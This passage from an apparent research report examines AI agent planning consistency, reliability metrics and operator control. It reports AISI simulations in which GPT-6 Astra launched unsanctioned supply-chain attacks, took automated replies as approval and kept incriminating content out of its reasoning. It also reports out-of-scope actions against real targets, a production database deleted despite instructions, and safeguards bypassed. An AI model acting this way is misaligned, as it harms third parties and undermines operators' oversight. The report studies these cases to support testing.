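| Runs completed after an error, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The trained version recovered better from mistakes than the original model, but did no better at a typical step. Its advantage appeared late in a run. When the researchers allowed only a few turns, the advantage shrank, and the original model did better on some tasks. The researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, so agents may handle their own mistakes differently.

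To see how whole runs can improve when single steps don't, Zhu and colleagues compared how likely each version was to produce a given run:

LLR = Σ_t [log π_RL(r_t | h_t) − log π_B(r_t | h_t)]

Here r_t is the response at step t, h_t is the record up to that point, and π_RL and π_B are the probabilities under the trained and the original model. Small differences multiply across steps, so if training doubles the probability of each response, a run of 30 steps becomes about a billion times as likely.

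On Terminal-Bench, the sum was about 228 for the trained version's successful runs, although the original model rated the individual actions in those runs as nearly as plausible as its own. The sum was 26 for the original model's successful runs, so even those were more likely under the trained version. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model better at combining steps it could already produce into longer sequences.

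*Beyond ReAct* (2025) studied plans that a model writes before it acts, each a diagram of tools with arrows showing which tools need the results of others. After supervised fine-tuning, 29.5% of Qwen3-8B's plans matched the reference exactly, and reinforcement learning raised this to 31.9%. *Beyond ReAct* explains the gain by saying that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model which tools to pick, while reinforcement learning teaches it how to connect them. A gain of 2.4 points is weak evidence for this explanation. Training was unstable for the smallest model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, and the paper warns that a model this small may learn to do as little as possible to avoid penalties.

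Labels such as "supervised" and "reinforcement" also cover a lot of variation. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and their combination on several datasets and model sizes, using the same prompt format. Within supervised fine-tuning, training a small set of added weights consistently worked better than training the whole model. The paper suggests that this preserves more of what the model already knew about using tools. So knowing that a developer used supervised fine-tuning would not be enough to predict how its agents plan.

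### Explanations that nobody has tested

Experiments on commercial models show that the harness, the prompt and the effort setting all change how agents plan. Controlled evidence on training comes almost entirely from open models, most of them much smaller than Claude or GPT. It shows that training can change how varied a model's plans are and how well the model recovers from errors, but it does not show which training produced the habits of a particular commercial family.

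GPT-5.5, for example, still edited with Python scripts at a higher effort setting and in another harness, so the habit most likely comes from the model itself. OpenAI could have rewarded short runs, used training examples that contained such scripts, or done neither on purpose, but choosing among these explanations would be a guess. Moonshot, unlike most developers, has described how it rewarded Kimi K2.5 for delegating.

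Szeider is also guessing when he suggests that the OpenAI models gave themselves projects in his task-free runs because training had biased them toward completing tasks. This is plausible, and Kellogg similarly suspects training for agentic work. But Szeider compared finished models that differed in much more than one stage of training, and he ran them at different temperatures.

A researcher could test this idea by training one copy of an open model with rewards for finishing tasks and another copy for the same amount on something else, then running each at least 20 or 30 times in the same harness without a task. If only the first copy started to set itself projects, the result would support Szeider's explanation. But it would show only what such training can do, and OpenAI would still have to disclose whether it trained GPT-5 and o3 that way.

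## What consistent planning implies for control

An operator controls an agent to the extent that they can predict what it will do and can redirect, limit and stop it. Consistent planning helps most with prediction. It also makes limits and stopping rules easier to set, but it doesn't show whether an agent will change its plan when its instructions change.

Suppose that in 29 of 30 runs, the calendar agent reads the code, writes a failing test, fixes the bug and runs the tests. Its owner can predict the next run fairly well, but still doesn't know whether the agent would leave the code alone when someone wants only a diagnosis, or what it might do in another run as unusual as the one exception.

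### Why consistency helps an operator

US aviation regulators require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time. Rabanser and colleagues apply this standard to agents, because good average performance is of little use if nobody can predict the next run. They also note that an agent is harder to audit, and may fail in different ways, if it takes a different route each time.

Consistent planning makes exceptions easier to notice. For example, if one hypothetical agent reads the code before editing it in 98% of runs and another does so in 60%, an alarm for edits without prior reading would go off in 2 of every 100 runs for the first agent and 40 for the second. A person can investigate two alarms but will probably start to ignore forty. Developers can also reproduce a recurring mistake, trace it to a cause and check the fix.

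When an agent does vary, the variation is a useful warning. Mehta compared two ways of predicting that an answer is wrong: how much repeated runs disagree, and how confident the model says it is. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These are the scores on 100 HotpotQA questions with five runs each:

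| Model | Disagreement between runs | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 |

Disagreement was the better warning for all three models. It worked least well for Claude, the most consistent of them, probably because an agent that nearly always does the same thing gives little sign of when it is wrong.

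### Habits the operator did not choose

A consistent agent repeats its errors along with its good work. The agent was consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions, depending on the model. A second copy of the same agent may not catch such errors.

These errors can also happen all at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 copies of an agent scheduling meetings, and each copy makes an unrelated mistake on 1% of days. On a typical day about ten copies are wrong, and their mistakes are easy to spot by comparing them with the rest. If instead every copy mishandles February 29, they can all work well for years and then fail on the same day, with no correct copy to compare them with.

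An agent may also keep a habit that its operator wants to change. When Liu and colleagues moved the reproduction step to after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first. That habit was harmless, but a harmful one could be just as hard to change. Training for consistency doesn't remove the problem, since Abichandani and colleagues made an agent more consistent without making it more successful. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants.

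An agent that plans consistently is not necessarily under control. That is no reason to prefer an agent whose planning varies, though, because a consistent fault is easier to fix once someone has found it.

### Whether inconsistency is the greater danger

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, an operator who watches for one pattern of bad behavior will miss most failures, because each takes a different form.

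The argument rests on splitting a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior over many attempts at the same task. Variance is how far the individual attempts scatter around that average. The main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

At 0, the model makes the same error every time. At 1, none of its error is systematic. For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and measured the squared distance from passing all of them. Suppose two invented agents each fail one of four tests in every run. One always fails the same test, and the other fails a random one:

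| | Always fails the same test | Fails a random test |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bias² | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.75 |

The two agents have the same success rate but need different remedies. A developer can look for the cause of the repeated failure, while the random failures may disappear if the agent tries again.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the split that works with probabilities:

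E[CE(y, f)] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y is the correct answer, and f is the set of probabilities the model gives to the options in one attempt. f̄ is the average of f over attempts, calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance.

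Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about risky AI behavior, such as how a model responds to the prospect of disconnection. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

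#### Reasoning length and difficulty

Error-incoherence was higher on multiple-choice questions that the models reasoned about for longer, and it rose with the number of actions in the software repairs. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so this result alone can't separate length from difficulty. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length for that question, and did the same with the number of actions on SWE-bench. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, though about as successful on average. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the variance, since a model may keep reasoning because it is already confused.

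Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget lets a model backtrack and correct itself. An unusually long run is therefore more cause for concern than a deliberately raised effort setting.

#### Model size

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest MMLU questions. Variance accounted for a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions, but on the hardest ones its share stayed level or rose with size. The researchers call this last trend noisy.

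The researchers looked for the same pattern in a simple artificial task. They trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an optimizer, an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The paper also includes a survey in which one group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but these impressions are weak evidence about how AI agents behave.

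Averaging several answers reliably reduced variance. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers cut it to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues note that agents can rarely use this method for real-world actions, because an operator usually can't restore the earlier state and try again.

#### Objections

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model is no more erratic in absolute terms. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, while a large one has 0.05 and 0.10. Error-incoherence rises from 40% in the small model to 67% in the large one, even though the large model has half the variance and far less total error.

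For a yes-or-no outcome, the measure also classes rare failures as incoherent by construction. If an agent fails with probability q, its squared error averages q. The squared bias is q², which leaves a variance of q(1 − q), so the share of variance is

q(1 − q) / q = 1 − q

A failure in 5% of runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 95%, whether the agent made random mistakes in those runs or followed a careful plan that it rarely adopts. The measure compares outcomes between runs and doesn't measure how purposefully the agent acted within a run.

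The choice of tasks also matters. Each has a known target, and the researchers believe that training hadn't given the models a badly specified goal for any of them. They accept that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong goal with less error. They conclude that research on goal specification becomes more important, so they aren't dismissing the concern that a model could consistently pursue a wrong goal.

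Mehta's results also suggest the opposite. Majority voting barely improved the agents' accuracy, which Mehta attributes to an early wrong action committing the agent to a wrong path. Both papers can be right, since Mehta's question-answering runs took only four or five steps and Hägele and colleagues found the least incoherence in short runs. But in Mehta's longer coding runs, GPT-5 also failed all five attempts on 19 of the 50 tasks. The evidence supports measuring both kinds of failure, but it doesn't show that either will dominate in the newest agents, which neither paper tested.

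### Consistency and the other parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability and measure each separately from the success rate.

| Dimension | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs match across five runs | Outcomes still vary a good deal, even with frontier models |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with faults and formats, but differ widely on rewording |
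| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Confidence levels have become more accurate, but on GAIA models are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | The newest models break fewer rules |

The researchers calculate the consistency of outcomes as follows:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

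T is the number of tasks, and p_t is the share of runs that succeed on task t. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2, so a score near 0.2 is not evidence of consistency.

Six of the 15 models came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google. Overall reliability was similar across the three developers and improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy did. Claude models' stated confidence was closer to their true success rate on both benchmarks. Gemini and many Claude models took more actions on GAIA's harder tasks, which made their costs less predictable. Within each company, the most capable models followed the rules best.

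Claude's good calibration is consistent with the low value of stated confidence in Mehta's test, because the two measure different things. A model that gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. An operator who chose a model for consistency alone could end up with a weaker one that is also worse calibrated and less safe, since calibration and safety generally improved with size.

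The safety score multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) · E(severity | violation)

An agent that commits a breach of the highest severity, 1.0, in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor breach, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of runs. Few operators would consider the two equally safe. An average can also hide a rare catastrophe, so the researchers keep safety out of the overall reliability score.

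These results come from one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the violations. The safety analysis used 26 customer-service tasks with five runs each, or 130 runs per model. Even no violations in 130 independent runs would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 2.3%.

### A test with two instructions

None of the twelve measures in that study directly tests whether an agent changes its plan when the user wants something different. The robustness test rewords an instruction but keeps its meaning, so a good agent should behave the same way. Most other studies of consistency repeat a single instruction, while Zhuo and Liu changed the instructions but ran each combination only once. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they measured how well runs matched a plan, not whether the differences between plans were larger than the variation between runs.

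A tester could fill this gap with a simple comparison:

1. Write two instructions that no single plan can satisfy, such as "fix the bug" and "find the cause but don't change the code."
2. Run the same configuration ten times under each, from the same starting point.
3. Calculate the average similarity between runs with the same instruction.
4. Calculate the average similarity between runs with different instructions.
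5. Check whether the runs did what each instruction required.

Ten runs per instruction give 90 pairs with the same instruction and 100 pairs with different ones. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Similarity within each instruction | Similarity between instructions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | The agent is consistent, but the instruction barely redirected it |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | The agent is consistent, and its plan moved |
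| 0.50 | 0.48 | The agent varies, and the instruction adds little to the variation |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | The agent varies, but the instruction still moved its plan |

The agents in the first two rows would both score 0.90 in a study that repeated only one instruction, even though the operator can redirect only one of them.

Even when an instruction changes the agent's plan, the new plan may not obey the instruction. Suppose the agent's usual run under "fix the bug" is search, read, edit, test. If told not to change the code, it could search, read and write a report, or it could search and then make three edits. Both runs have a tool sequence similarity of 0.5 to the usual run, but only the first obeys the instruction. The tester therefore has to count runs that contain a forbidden edit as well as calculate similarity.

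A small difference, such as 0.90 versus 0.88, can arise by chance. To check, the tester can shuffle the instruction labels among the runs many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Three runs per instruction are too few for this, because even if the scores for two instructions separated perfectly, one in ten of the possible groupings would produce a gap that large. With four runs per instruction, one in 35 would.

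The test should also include a reworded version of one instruction. If changing a few words changes the plan as much as changing the goal does, the agent is sensitive to instructions but hard to steer. Operators often change their minds after work has begun, so some runs should receive the second instruction halfway through, and the tester should compare only the steps that follow it. One pair of instructions can't establish how steerable an agent is in general, because an agent may obey some instructions every time and others never, as coding agents did with the standing instructions in project files.

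### Limits and stopping rules

Consistency helps an operator choose limits that don't interfere with normal work. If the calendar agent has never used the network in 59 runs, its owner can probably remove network access without making the agent less useful. Only removing access prevents network use, because the 59 runs are compatible with the agent using the network in up to 5% of future runs.

Consistent run lengths also allow tighter cutoffs. In Mehta's coding runs, the standard deviation in the number of steps was 17.7% of the average for Claude and 68.9% for Llama. If a job averages 40 steps for each, and the operator stops any run more than three standard deviations over the average, the cutoff would be about 61 steps for Claude and 123 for Llama. A Llama agent stuck in a loop could therefore take about twice as many steps before the harness ended the run.

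The harness can stop an agent without the model's cooperation by no longer carrying out its actions, but it can't undo an action that has already taken effect. A single action can do the damage before the harness stops the agent. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that bypassed the user's confirmation and made a purchase.

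Whether an agent stops when told to depends on the model. A tester can measure this by sending a stop message at different points in a run and counting the actions that follow. Runs without a stop message provide no evidence of how the agent would respond to one, however similar those runs are.

### Rare steps and the GPT-6 Astra tests

An agent that plans in the usual way in most runs can still occasionally choose a step nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an example on September 28, 2026. In its simulated security tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software outside the defined scope on its own initiative. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did.

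AISI's paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), describes unusual conditions:

- The attacks took place in a simulation and touched no live systems.
- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block harmful cyber activity.
- The models ran at maximum reasoning effort unless the paper notes otherwise.
- AISI measured behavior over 90 scenarios. Most began with a compaction message, a summary that replaces the earlier record of a run when it gets too long.

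By the formula for rare behaviors, a tester would need 9 runs of Astra or 47 runs of Sol to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one complete attack. With five runs, the number common in consistency studies, the tester would miss the behavior 18% of the time with Astra and 72% of the time with Sol. These figures assume that every run draws from the same mix of scenarios. If the attacks cluster in a few scenarios, a tester could repeat one of the others hundreds of times without seeing an attack.

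The case also shows a problem with treating rare failures as accidents. Applying the squared-error formula to the attacks gives an error-incoherence of 71% for Astra and 94% for Sol. Sol's attacks look more accidental only because Sol attacks less often. Completing an attack takes many connected steps, so an agent's behavior in one run can be highly purposeful even if most other runs contain nothing like it.

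In the two-instruction test, AISI then reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to a list of local components. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so the clearer instruction didn't fully control the behavior.

Asking for approval was not a reliable safeguard either. Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so an operator who counted permission requests might have judged Astra the most cautious of the three.

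The measured rate also depends on what testers count. In an earlier set of cybersecurity tests, AISI gave each task a defined scope and counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action toward the goal as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. That is twice its rate of complete attacks in the Astra study, but the tasks differed and many kinds of cheating fall far short of an attack.

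OpenAI's own results are more favorable to Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that in a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior in 54,218 tasks (about one per 1,600), while Sol received 73 (about one per 740).

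The two sets of results aren't necessarily contradictory, since Astra can behave better than Sol in some settings and worse in others. AISI based its scenarios on an earlier incident, while OpenAI simulated everyday tasks in which few agents would have any reason to attack. AISI also counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as the decision to try, so some of the gap between Astra and Sol could reflect ability.

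At OpenAI's rate, a tester would need about 4,800 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one serious flag from Astra. A company that gave Astra 10,000 tasks a day would still get about six serious flags daily. The flagged actions included using a service credential to read Slack messages and changing a script to bypass a production safeguard.

According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI later shelved the October release of Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the behavior AISI found, but this is the outlet's own interpretation.

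### Whether test behavior carries over to use

The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often Astra attacks anything in ordinary use. Most users don't run it at maximum effort in scenarios that resemble a past security incident, and the public version has safeguards that AISI says would probably have blocked much of the behavior. The model may also have acted less carefully because it noticed signs that the environment was simulated.

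But awareness of a test can also make a model behave better, so the true risk could be higher or lower than tests suggest. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card on September 9, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there, so reading that reasoning is a less dependable way to find out whether Astra has recognized a test.

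Szeider's task-free runs have the same problem on a smaller scale. None of his agents asked for more capabilities in 18 runs, but that result is still consistent with a true request rate of up to 15%.

Some evidence comes from outside simulations. In July 2026, agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organizations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had gone beyond the scope in 10 of them. These were one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. One run in 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 15%, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Sol's 6.3% rate in the simulation.

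The July incident shows that out-of-scope behavior can reach real systems, although it happened during a test. Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* that AISI couldn't determine whether the agents understood that they were acting on the real world or thought they were in a fictional scenario. The answer makes no difference to the people affected, but an operator who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know it. Clearer information might correct an agent that mistook reality for a test, whereas an agent that understood the situation would need different training or tighter limits.

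Rates measured on one version may not apply to the next. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and that AISI again tested a pre-release version without the public safeguards. To get a rate for a deployed agent, an operator has to measure that agent with its own tools, instructions and safeguards, and again whenever one of them changes.
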